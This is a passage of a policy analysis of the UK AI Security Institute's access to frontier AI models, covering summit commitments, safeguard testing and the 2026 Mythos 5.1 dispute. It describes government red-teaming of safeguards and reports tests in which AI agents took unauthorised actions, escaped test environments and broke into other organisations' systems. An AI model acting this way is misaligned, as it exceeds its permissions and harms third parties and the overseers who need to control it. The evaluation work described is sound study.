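- the ability to turn safeguards on and off;
- fine-tuning;
- regular technical discussions with the lab's staff, and the results of the lab's own tests;
- guarantees that the lab will not log the tests;
- enough time.

The list does not include the weights.

Two labs had provided much of this access by 12 September 2025, when both published accounts of their work with the British and American testing bodies. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how, from May 2025, UK AISI attacked the company's safeguards against biological misuse, including those for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI supplied helpful-only models and unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, and shared its internal guidance on what counts as misuse. It switched off individual protections so that the testers could examine particular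 parts of the system, and disabled the mechanism that would normally have banned their accounts. The testers could also read the written reasoning of the models OpenAI uses to monitor conversations, which let them see why an attack had failed.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar arrangements. The company provided versions of its models that ranged from unprotected to fully safeguarded, so that testers could develop an attack on an easy target and then refine it against harder ones. It gave them details of how its safeguards worked, records of known weaknesses and its detailed rules on prohibited requests. Testers could also see its classifiers' scores as they worked.

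This access goes far beyond a chat window and is closest to the middle of the three levels that Charnock and Casper propose, which combines grey-box access with substantial information. Neither company mentions sharing weights or training data, or offering fine-tuning, but their lists may be incomplete. Google DeepMind's arrangements are harder to judge because, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), the company often mentions outside assessments without naming the assessors.

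The labs had an obvious interest in looking open, so corroboration from the government's testers is useful. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both companies gave the Institute "in-depth model access", including tools and details of safeguards that were not public. But the notice is short and refers readers to the companies' own posts for details. The public also learned from OpenAI, rather than the Institute, that the Institute thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger during the work.

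Testing safeguards in this way changes the relationship that the 2023 compromise set up. The Institute has good reason to hide its questions from the lab when it measures what a model can do, but to help repair a safeguard it has to explain how it got through. According to OpenAI, the Institute's attacks led to more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI made changes and let the testers try again. The two teams met about once a week, and Anthropic was in daily contact with its government testers during critical phases. Kwak thought that such frequent contact could lead regulators to adopt an industry's outlook. These meetings were about how to break the company's product, though, so it is not obvious that they would lead testers to share the company's view of itself.

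The labs still decided whether to grant access, and both companies called the arrangements voluntary. In 2026 it became clear that the US government could also interfere. In September, ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* relayed a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the Institute until American authorities had tested them. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that Washington reversed the policy in October. Even then, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, Narayan, the AI minister, said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

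### What evaluators are now asking for

Researchers outside the labs mostly think that testers need deeper access. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that testers will learn less and less from queries alone, and that answering high-stakes questions may require access to a model's internals as well as "outside-the-box" access to material such as source code, training data and the company's own test results. It describes both kinds of access as currently "highly limited" and says that even query access is at the developer's discretion.

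The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits the companies that sign it to giving independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources". Where appropriate, this includes access to a model's internal components and to versions without safeguards. But the code does not define how much is sufficient, as Hurel and colleagues point out, so a company and an evaluator can still disagree about what it requires.

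Even if a lab provided everything in the table, testing its models would not show whether the company follows its own security rules, or what its staff allow unreleased models to do internally. To judge that, outsiders have to observe the company at work. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that most outside evaluations have not included access to a developer's live internal systems. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, piloted what the paper calls the first embedded assessment in March 2026.

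Charnock and Casper accept that more access creates security problems and takes up staff and resources. It can also make an evaluator more reliant on the company it is evaluating. The Institute wanted the labs' internal results so that it could calibrate its own, and advice from their staff on how to get the best performance out of a model. Both improve the tests, but they also let a lab help decide what a normal result looks like, and a tester who works inside a company for weeks will hear a great deal of its reasoning. Holding the weights would give the Institute more independence, but only if it had people who could work with them unaided.

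### Whether limited access changed officials' minds

The access arrangements show that the Institute has had to take a lot on trust. This makes it dependent on the labs, but does not by itself show cognitive capture. Officials who had adopted the labs' outlook should have been content with the access the labs offered, and the Institute's technical staff were not. The government asked for the weights in 2023, the Institute later published its list of needs, and Irving kept open the possibility of asking for the weights again. This looks more like dependence without changed beliefs, but it is not conclusive, because the list left out the weights, the one thing the labs had flatly refused. Officials may have left them out because they had learned not to make hopeless requests, or because they did not need them for the tests they had planned.

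The best evidence for capture in this episode is officials' private admission that asking for the weights had been a mistake. They might have meant that the labs were right and no government should hold the weights, that the request had damaged a relationship they needed, or that they had asked for something they could not yet use. TIME's account supports the last two readings, since it mentions the chat interface and the wish to stay on good terms, and does not report that the labs' security argument had persuaded anyone. However, the account is a journalist's paraphrase of unnamed people, who may not all have meant the same thing.

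Access could also have influenced the government by limiting which risks testers could measure, even if it changed no one's opinion of the labs. Testers using a chat window can count how many questions about pathogens a model answers correctly, but they can't inspect its training data or watch what happens when an employer starts using it. After a few years there are graphs for some risks and not others, and a minister who reads them may conclude that the risks with graphs are the ones that matter. Evaluators told the Ada Lovelace Institute in 2024 that current practice suited companies better than it suited regulators or the public.

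But limited access does not explain everything the Institute chose to test. It said it picked subjects based on how much harm they could do and where the government had special expertise, such as national security. Critics accuse it of neglecting other subjects, some of which can be tested with very little help from the labs. Anyone with an ordinary account can test a chatbot for bias, so the Institute did not drop that subject in 2025 because a lab had refused it access.

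## Testing promised at the summits and testing carried out

In June 2023 the labs promised "early or priority access" without specifying whether testers would see a model before the public did. Sunak announced a firmer commitment at Bletchley on 2 November. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (Sunak, 2023), he told delegates that until then only the companies developing new models had tested their safety, but that governments and companies had now reached a "landmark agreement" on "testing the safety of new AI models before they are released". Critics later accused the labs of breaking this promise, so it matters what the companies had agreed to.

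### The Bletchley statement on testing

The UK government published the text the same day, under the title *Safety Testing* (2023). It is an unsigned chair's statement in which Britain, as host, summarised the conclusions of a session's participants. Governments alone had agreed the Bletchley Declaration, a separate document, the day before. The participants in the testing session were ten countries, the European Union and the developers Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. China had signed the Declaration but does not appear in the testing statement.

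The text is mildly worded. Participants "recognised the importance of" governments and developers working together to test the next generation of models. They "acknowledged" that rigorous assessment of a new model's risks, both before and after deployment, was critical. Developers accepted a responsibility to devise and carry out their own safety tests. Nothing in the text commits a company to give the Institute, or anyone else, an unreleased model, so a company could have endorsed all of it and still withheld its next model until launch.

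In the passage on outside testing, governments recognised "their increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken" for frontier models "developed within their countries". OpenAI and Anthropic are American, so on a plain reading the US government was to ensure that their models were tested. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company, so either the British or the US government could have claimed that role for its models. A further clause preserves governments' responsibility to protect their citizens from models deployed in their countries. That gave Britain grounds for asking to see American models, but it did not oblige the companies to agree.

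Sunak's speech also went beyond this text by welcoming the companies' agreement to "deepen the privileged access" Britain had to their models. The statement contains no such agreement. The companies may have given him a private assurance, or he may have presented a modest document as favourably as he could at the end of his own summit. *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, the UK government's press release from that day, has a similar gap. It quotes Sunak calling the outcome a "historic agreement", but the officials who described the details wrote only that governments had a role in seeing that external testing took place. Neither Hassabis nor Amodei promised the new Institute a model in their statements for the release. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, warned that voluntary commitments would "not be meaningful without more accountability".

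Some journalists noticed that the companies had conceded little. *At UK's AI Summit developers and govts agree on testing*, a news report, describes an agreement "on the principle" that new models should be rigorously assessed. UKTN (2023), a technology news site, wrote that it was unclear whether the agreement was voluntary or binding. On the same day, the Labour Party, then in opposition, promised to make companies submit new models for independent tests before release.

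Officials nevertheless continued to describe the agreement in Sunak's terms. Hogarth (2024) wrote in his *third progress report* that nine leading AI companies had agreed to work with governments to test their next generation of models before and after release. Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, also spoke of nine developers when he gave evidence to MPs. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024) quotes him and lists all ten names from the statement in a footnote, so the figure of nine presumably counts Google and Google DeepMind as one company. Clifford described the testing more narrowly than Hogarth, saying it was for "the most extreme risks", although the statement also covers risks to society.

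### What 16 companies agreed to in Seoul

The next summit, in Seoul, produced a text that the companies themselves had agreed to, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies accepted it on 21 May 2024. TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit* lists all nine of the Bletchley companies, along with Cohere (Canada), IBM (United States), Naver and Samsung Electronics (South Korea), G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates), and Zhipu.ai (China). More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

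These commitments set out what a company must do on its own much more specifically than the Bletchley statement did. Each company would publish a safety framework explaining how it measures the risks of its frontier models and which risks it would consider intolerable. The strictest promise, highlighted in the UK government's press release from Seoul, is that in the most extreme circumstances a company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds. The companies would set those thresholds themselves, with input from "trusted actors including home governments as appropriate", and publish them before the Paris summit.

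The text is looser on outside testing. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reports that the companies affirmed current best practice, including internal and external red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). A company can meet that commitment by hiring a private firm. The companies also promised to tell the public how they carry out the commitments, unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit. In that case, they should share the more detailed information with "trusted actors, including their respective home governments or appointed body", according to the text of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in AGORA, an online archive of AI governance documents.

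Although Britain co-hosted the summit, it is not the home country of any of the 16 companies on TechRepublic's list. A company could still have chosen to treat the British Institute as a trusted actor. But the passage is about sharing information, and a company can share a lot of information about a model without letting anyone test it.

Neither summit bound any company to give the Institute a model before release. The three labs' loose promise of June 2023 had come closer to doing so.

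### MPs ask who refused

By the Seoul summit, people in Westminster were asking whether the labs had kept the Bletchley agreement. In his report of 5 February 2024, Hogarth wrote, "We have started pre-deployment testing on models from leading AI companies," but did not name the models or the companies. In April, Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had let the Institute test a model, Gemini, before release, and that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had yet to do so. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-deployment testing was a nice idea but very hard to put into practice.

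Hogarth and Politico can both be right if Hogarth used the plural loosely, or if Politico's sources did not know about every test. The government did nothing to settle the matter. In the Commons on 17 April, Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State, did not confirm which models the Institute would test before release.

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, the group of MPs that scrutinised Donelan's department, addressed this in its report of 28 May. The MPs praised the Institute's researchers and said the Institute had played a "decisive role" in shaping Britain's approach to regulation. But they were worried by suggestions that it could not get access to unreleased models, which, "if true", would undermine the mission the government had given it. The MPs had not established the facts themselves and relied on Politico's article for the claim about access. Their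 caution was appropriate, because a single news report about confidential negotiations is weak evidence for an accusation against three companies.

They asked the government for the information that would settle it:

- which models the Institute had tested before deployment, how, and with what results;
- whether developers had changed their models because of the tests, or had declined to when asked;
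- which models the Institute had failed to get access to, and why;
- the names of any developers that had refused, with their justification.

They added that a refusal would be a "contravention of the reported agreement" at Bletchley. They attributed Sunak's version of the agreement to a text that does not contain it, although the word "reported" suggests they had some doubts.

The government had not answered before the general election, and the new Labour government replied on 10 January 2025, in the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025). According to the lawyer Whittaker's summary, *Governance of AI*, the Institute was working with multiple developers, but the government could not publish many of the details because they were commercially sensitive. The MPs therefore did not receive the list they had requested.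 The law firm Wiggin's *Governance of AI* adds that work was continuing on "securing access agreements" with the developers for testing before and after deployment.

That phrase is more informative than the refusal to give details, because it shows that fourteen months after Sunak announced a landmark agreement, his successors were still trying to secure agreements with the companies on the same subject. Signed agreements were evidently possible, since TIME reports that the American AI Safety Institute had obtained them from OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. Both companies had signed with their home government, as the Bletchley statement envisaged.

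By then Politico's account was out of date for OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the three companies. Each had given the British Institute at least one model before launch, so in their case the trouble in April looks like delay. There is no comparable evidence for Meta. Testing before release matters more for a company like Meta, which was then publishing the weights of its leading models and so could not withdraw them.

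### Gemini 2.5 Pro

The clearest case of a lab not providing a model in time involves Google DeepMind, which had apparently been the most cooperative company in 2024. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without details of its safety testing. On 29 August PauseAI UK, which campaigns for a pause in advanced AI development, published a letter whose signatories called this a dangerous precedent and asked Google to clarify its commitment. They included Baroness Kidron, a digital rights campaigner, and Des Browne, a former Defence Secretary.

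Google DeepMind did not answer a press enquiry about whether any government had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. It later told TIME that it had shared the model with the Institute, but TIME reported that the Institute did not have access before the release.

Google did not breach the Bletchley statement, which did not require companies to give anyone access to their models, though the principle of testing before deployment was plainly not met. The Seoul commitments did not require Google to go to the Institute for testing either. The letter's complaint about the missing details was stronger, because Google had promised in Seoul to be open about its risk assessments and about how outsiders, including governments, took part in them. Google could have cited the exception for sensitive commercial information, but it is hard to see what sensitive information it would have revealed by saying whether a government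 body had tested a model that was already on sale.

The meaning of "release" is also open to argument. Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, reported that civil society groups thought Google DeepMind was failing in its commitments "through a novel way to release new models". A company can let the public use a trial version for some weeks, give the model to testers during that time, and then announce the finished product and say that the testers had it before the official launch. By then, anyone who wanted to misuse the model has already had the chance. Neither the Bletchley statement nor Sunak's speech defines deployment or release precisely enough to rule this out.

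### Tests that became public

Some of the Institute's tests became public through company documents, others through unnamed sources or ministers. The table lists well-documented cases and who vouched for each.

| Model and maker | When the test became public | Who confirmed it | Access before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra, Google DeepMind | January 2025; Politico had reported a Gemini test in April 2024 | Three unnamed people who spoke to TIME | Yes |
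| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic | 2024 | Anthropic, in its launch documents, according to TIME | Yes |
| o1, OpenAI | 2024 | OpenAI, in its launch documents, according to TIME | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind | August 2025 | Google DeepMind, which confirmed that it had shared the model | No, according to TIME's report of the dispute |
| Gemini 3, Google DeepMind | By January 2026 | Nobody in government; the claim appears in a parliamentary question | Yes, if the question was accurate |
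| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI | September 2026 | The Cabinet Office | Yes |
| Gemini 4 Argon, Google DeepMind | October 2026 | Narayan, the AI minister | Unclear; he said that tests were under way |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI | December 2026 | The Institute | Unclear |

Two of TIME's sources said the test of Gemini Ultra found no significant risks beyond those already known. A company would be happy to publicise such a result, yet the test stayed largely out of public view. A lack of announcements is therefore poor evidence that the Institute was not testing.

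The entry for Gemini 3 comes from a question of 2 January 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The questioner assumed that Google DeepMind had provided Gemini 3 before deployment, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Narayan replied on 14 January that, because of commercial and security sensitivities, the government "does not give a running commentary" on which models the Institute was testing or had access to. He neither accepted nor corrected the claim about Gemini 3.

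By the end of the year the government was more open about testing. In September the Cabinet Office volunteered that the Institute had tested GPT-6 Astra, while the press was asking why another lab had withheld a model. On 1 December the Institute published results for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra by name. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* describes the test, Zero Energy, which simulates the computer network of a fictional company with valuable research to protect. The Institute had spent five months designing, building and securing it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours without human help, and the Institute reported that models had solved it the first time it was used.

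The simulated network had no human defenders, and the safeguards that normally stop the models helping with attacks were off. The Institute called its findings a conservative estimate of what the models could do. The findings are very unflattering on safety, although a company selling to cyber-security customers may not mind. The Institute can evidently name a model, its maker and an alarming result when it decides to, so it could presumably have told MPs more about earlier models, at least once they were on sale.

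### Why three out of 16 is not a rate

*Our First Year*, by Oliver Ilott, the Institute's director, and Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, gave the first total in November 2024, reporting that the Institute had evaluated 16 models in its first year. TIME repeated the figure in January 2025 and added that at least three of the tests had taken place before launch. These figures do not show that the labs kept their word in only three of 16 cases, or about 19 per cent.

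The count of three tests is a minimum because it includes only the two that companies mentioned in their launch documents and the one that people told a journalist about. Even the two company-reported tests may be an undercount, because Anthropic released both an original and an upgraded model under the name Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, and TIME's list treats them as one.

The Institute's results for five publicly available models, published in May 2024, also suggest a rough maximum. If it had tested none of the five before release, at most 11 of the 16 tests could have come before launch, or 69 per cent. The true share could then lie anywhere from 19 to 69 per cent, but even this range is uncertain. The Institute may have tested some of the five both before and after release. And o1 might be among TIME's three but not among the 16, since Ilott and Leung made their count two months before TIME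 published.

Dividing by 16 doesn't show whether the companies kept a promise, because 16 is the number of models the Institute tested, not the number the companies should have provided. The Institute also tests models that have been on the market for some time. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers more than 30 systems tested over two years. Some date from as early as 2022, before the Institute or the Taskforce existed, so nobody could have given those models to the Institute before release.

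To calculate a proper rate, an outsider would have to know which releases the Bletchley participants meant by "next generation" and which of those the Institute had requested. The Institute does not request every model. The Commons committee's report quotes it as selecting models by their estimated risk, based on factors such as the computing power used in training and how widely available they would be. If the labs release 12 important models in a year, and the Institute requests eight and receives six in time, it has tested half of the models and three quarters of those it requested. If the companies announce only three of the six tests, the public knows about tests on a quarter of the models. An outsider cannot tell whether a lab refused to hand over a model, the Institute never requested it, or the Institute tested it in secret.

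The total has since risen, but it is no more useful. In an answer of 28 October 2025, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Narayan told Parliament that the Institute had tested over 30 models, both before and after deployment, in voluntary collaboration with the companies, but he did not say how many were tested at each stage. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* combines the Institute's results, and the Institute says there that it does not aim to compare particular models or developers.

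Ministers and the Institute give two reasons for secrecy, security and commercial sensitivity. Security justifies withholding the details of a test, since a description of how testers got a model to help with a cyber-attack would also help attackers, but it does not explain why the public cannot know that a test took place. Commercial sensitivity justifies concealing a model that a company has not yet announced, but mostly stops applying once the model launches. Neither reason would prevent the Institute from publishing how many models it asked for each year, how many it received before release and how many it received late. In a year with few releases, these figures might reveal which lab had refused access, which could be a reason for officials not to publish them.

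### Whether anyone broke a promise

The published texts alone do not show that the labs broke their word. The best support for that accusation is the agreement on testing before release that, according to TIME, Sunak got from the three chief executives in May 2023. If that agreement covered every major model and carried over to the next government, Google DeepMind broke it with Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the agreement was made in a conversation known through a journalist's account, and the two sides then negotiated weaker wording. Sunak was also out of office by March 2025.

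Unannounced testing accounts for part of the apparent shortfall. Gemini Ultra is a proven example, and the total of more than 30 models tested could include others. Unannounced testing cannot explain the case of Gemini 2.5 Pro, because the company said it had shared the model and the dispute was about when.

The simplest explanation for most of the record is that the companies made a vague promise and the government described it as a firm one. Sunak needed a result from his summit, and the labs got credit for openness without giving anything up. A politician's ordinary wish to announce a success is enough to explain the exaggeration, whether or not officials had adopted the labs' view of AI. But the exaggeration also hurt the labs, because it let MPs hold them to a stricter standard than anything they had agreed to in writing at Bletchley.

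The government's later conduct again looks more like dependence than cognitive capture, because officials were still trying to secure access agreements in January 2025 while ministers would not tell Parliament which companies had been slow. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee kept pressing the government, asking in a later letter whether it still believed that voluntary commitments from frontier AI companies "remain sufficient".

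## Bargaining power when access is voluntary

A company that voluntarily gives the Institute access to its models can also stop doing so. The Institute needs new models from the same few labs several times a year, so each lab has some power over it even if nobody ever makes a threat. This power can affect what officials publish and request without changing what they think of the labs.

### How the risk of losing access works

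If the Institute finds that a lab's new model behaves badly, its staff have to decide whether to publish the finding and name the lab. Publishing has a public benefit, B, but it raises the chance that the lab withholds its next model by some amount, p. Testing that next model before release has a value, V. Officials who care only about public safety should publish if B is greater than p × V. If they estimate B at 10, V at 100 and p at 5 percentage points, the expected loss is 5, so they publish. If they estimate p at 20 percentage points instead, the expected loss is 20, so they keep quiet or publish something vaguer.

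Nobody at the Institute could fill in these numbers reliably, but the example shows why officials can soften a report without changing their opinion of the model. The lab doesn't have to say anything, because p is the officials' own guess about how it would react, and a cautious official may guess too high. Outsiders see only the published report, so they can't easily tell whether officials toned it down or had little to report.

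A lab that stops cooperating also gives up skilled testing at public expense, looks as if it has something to hide, and gives ministers a reason to legislate. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, made that threat in August 2026, when he said that binding rules could follow if the voluntary arrangements no longer protected the public, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. A lab may therefore be quite unlikely to withdraw over a single critical report.

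Ministers also have an economic reason to stay on good terms with the labs. TIME put the British AI economy at £5.8 billion in 2023 and noted that the heads of these companies can expand that industry or pull out of it. A minister who wants a new data centre or research office may be lenient with a lab whatever the Institute's testers think, and would have the same motive even if the Institute had a legal right to access every model.

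### Keeping the labs friendly

After the labs refused to hand over their model weights in 2023, officials concluded that staying on good terms with the companies mattered far more than pressing them and risking the Institute's access. TIME called the experience "an early lesson in where the real power lay". This is a journalist's summary of what unnamed people recalled more than a year later, but the Institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, said something similar on the record. He told the magazine that the Institute wanted to preserve its relationships with the labs, and that such relationships were hard to avoid "if you're in a purely voluntary regime".

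Irving did not say that the Institute had held anything back, and most inspectors who rely on cooperation would probably describe their position similarly. His remark is still useful because he attributed the closeness to the lack of legal powers and did not claim that the labs deserved the Institute's trust. An official who had absorbed the labs' outlook would have had less reason to mention the law.

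By September 2026 the Institute's director, Henry de Zoete, was presenting its relationships with AI companies as an asset. "The trusted relationships AISI holds enable us to test a range of models," he wrote to a Commons committee, in a letter quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. He also told the MPs that the Institute spoke daily with companies, including Anthropic.

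The same committee had found the Institute much harder to reach. On 7 September its chair, Liam Byrne, complained to de Zoete that MPs had asked for a meeting in July, waited almost two months for an answer, and then been offered a date when Parliament would not be sitting. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, called the meeting central to the committee's inquiry and said this was not how public institutions should work with Parliament. MPs have no model to withhold, so a body short of time could risk less by putting them off than by putting off a lab. But the government had also abolished the Institute's department that July and moved the Institute to the Cabinet Office, and that could explain the slow reply just as well.

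### What the Institute publishes

In January 2025 TIME reported that the Institute often did not disclose its results, or say whether companies had acted on them, for reasons of security and intellectual property. The intellectual property argument has some force, because a report on how testers defeated a safeguard can reveal how it works, and a lab that shared internal documents in confidence would share fewer after seeing them in print. But an Institute afraid of losing access would probably publish much the same way and could give the same reasons, so its nondisclosure can't settle whether the labs' leverage affects it. The findings it did publish against a lab's interest are more useful evidence.

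One early example came from joint tests with the American institute on a version of Anthropic's Claude. The testers reported that users could "routinely" get round the model's safeguards, an awkward finding for Anthropic. They also found the model better than any other they had tested at software tasks that might speed up AI research, a result the company could have used in its advertising.

The Institute's work on Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 raises the same difficulty. Anthropic had announced the model but restricted it to selected partners because of its skill at cyber-attacks. Within six days the Institute published its own results (Farrell, 2026, *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*). Mythos was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts (TNW, *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos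 5.1, the FT reports*). On 15 April ministers cited the Institute's testing in the UK government's *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026). The findings were alarming, but they supported Anthropic's own explanation for restricting the model, so publishing them probably carried little risk of offending the company.

The Institute took a greater risk on 4 August, when it published a report on "unsanctioned agent behaviour", its term for AI agents doing things during tests that nobody had authorised. In an article on the later dispute, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs of tasks that involved looking for software vulnerabilities, 17 of them involving Anthropic's Mythos 5. TNW says the testers also caught OpenAI's agents. The totals don't include the number of runs for each model, so they can't show which model took unsanctioned actions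 more often.

Some of the actions took place on the live internet. Anthropic replied that the test had used a version of Mythos 5 without its usual restrictions and had deliberately given it internet access, according to *Anthropic İngiltere’ye kapıyı kapattı*, a report in the Turkish business newspaper Dünya. The company also promised to investigate. Its objection is relevant to how often a customer's copy would behave like this, but it does not explain why a model with internet access would go beyond its instructions.

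This is good evidence that the Institute will publish an unwelcome finding about a major lab and name the lab. But IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* points out that the report came after Anthropic had admitted that its agents had escaped test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. The evidence is weaker for that reason, because much of the damage to Anthropic's reputation had already happened and it was safer for the Institute to speak.

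The Institute has also been blunt about the industry as a whole. In late November its directors wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham that existing safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence they would be adequate for much more capable systems. The letter is quoted here from The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The Institute published the full text at Burnham's request as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The Institute is less likely to lose access by criticising every company's methods than by criticising one company's product.

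An outsider could look for the effect of the companies' leverage more directly by comparing the Institute's reports on closed models with its reports on models whose weights anyone can download. Nobody can withdraw a downloaded model, so fear of losing access should not soften the reports on open models. If the Institute was consistently franker about open models of similar importance, leverage would be a plausible reason. Another could be that closed labs share more confidential material, which the Institute has to protect.

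### The dispute over Mythos 5.1

The US government began to control who could use Anthropic's strongest models some months before the Institute went without access to one. In mid-June 2026 a British minister told the House of Lords that the Institute had been among a handful of organisations with both Mythos and Fable before release, according to the debate reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications* (2026). That month the US government imposed temporary export restrictions on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and foreign users lost access to both. In late June it let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and institutions, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 in July.

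The restrictions worried the British government. The Financial Times reported in August that the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of the risks of losing access to the newest models, according to *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, Minval Politika's Russian-language summary of the coverage. Narayan sounded more confident in public, saying that month that Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies.

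On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a limited set of approved partners, all of them American, and Fable 5.1 to a wider public. Dünya reports that both use the same underlying model but that Fable has stricter safeguards on cyber-security and biology. The Institute had not tested Mythos 5.1 before the launch.

The Financial Times broke the story about a week later and said it was the first time a company had kept a major model from the Institute before release. IT Pro made the narrower claim that it was the first time Anthropic had left the Institute out. Both claims need qualifying, because the Institute did not have Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro before its 2025 release, and Politico reported in April 2024 that Anthropic had yet to provide any model early. The new development was that a lab had stopped a practice that had become routine.

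Officials reacted differently in private and in public. An unnamed government source told the Financial Times that national security officials feared this was the start of a trend. On 9 September, when the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked about the report in the Commons, Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security and said it could also help keep the country safe. He did not criticise Anthropic in the answer LBC quoted. The Cabinet Office said the Institute continued to work closely with the company. Officials who were annoyed but wanted access to the next model would respond this way in public, but governments are also often polite to allies and investors.

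De Zoete then acknowledged the gap in a letter to the Business and Trade Committee, which published *Guardrails for growth* two months later. In a passage quoted by The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, he wrote that Anthropic "made clear" at the launch that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". This agrees with Anthropic's own announcement and means that the company had not singled out the Institute. But a rule about who may use a model after its launch does not explain why Anthropic made no exception for a government tester, which normally sees a model before customers do.

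On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the Institute until American authorities had tested them. Politico cited a person familiar with the matter and a senior US official. According to Mint, they said the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the President on cyber-security. The US official said Washington wanted to make sure American systems were secure before sharing the models with partners. A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Neither company confirmed it, and the White House did not reply to Politico or Bloomberg (Stan, 2026, *White House asks OpenAI and Anthropic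 to hold AI models*).

On 12 October Narayan said in a speech in London that the government had been working with Washington and the labs to "retain access" to the most powerful models before release. *UK says it will again test OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that Bloomberg described this as a reversal of American policy and that the Telegraph credited Narayan's lobbying. By saying "retain", Narayan avoided admitting that the Institute had lost any access. The only model he named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, although the reported request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. He told reporters he was "very confident" that the Institute would be able to test the latest generation, but he was cautious about how long any arrangement would last.

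The table separates what someone has confirmed by name from what rests on unnamed sources.

| Claim | Who supports it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The Institute did not test Mythos 5.1 before its launch | De Zoete, in his letter to MPs | Confirmed |
| At launch, Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to American organisations | Anthropic's announcement | Confirmed |
| The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to wait for a US review | Politico's two sources and a British official, all unnamed | Reported by two news organisations, with no public confirmation from the White House or the companies |
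| An American request caused Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1 | Some British officials, who suspected it | Unconfirmed |
| The Institute also missed the models launched on 22 September | Press reports that drew on Politico | Unconfirmed; The Indian Express notes that ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access |
| The Institute would be able to test new models before release | Narayan | Announced by the British government, with no date for Mythos 5.1 |

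### Anthropic's decision or Washington's

Several facts suggest that American pressure was the main cause. Washington had already restricted the previous Mythos model. Anthropic's announcement said it was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to widen access to partners at home and abroad, which a company would have little need to do if it alone controlled the list. The senior official told Politico that reviewing every new frontier model first "has been our policy".

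That last claim is hard to reconcile with GPT-6 Astra, which the Institute tested before its release in early September. American reviewers may have finished with Astra early enough for the Institute to test it before release, or the official may have presented a new policy as an old one. Business Standard calls it a change of policy. Nobody has published the date of the request, so the request could have come after Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1.

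Anthropic also had reasons of its own. Minval Politika describes it as worth close to $1 trillion and preparing to sell shares to the public within weeks, and its relations with the US government had been poor all year. Such a company might keep a sensitive model in the US without being asked. If so, Anthropic was guessing how a more powerful party would react, as the Institute does when it decides how frank to be about a lab.

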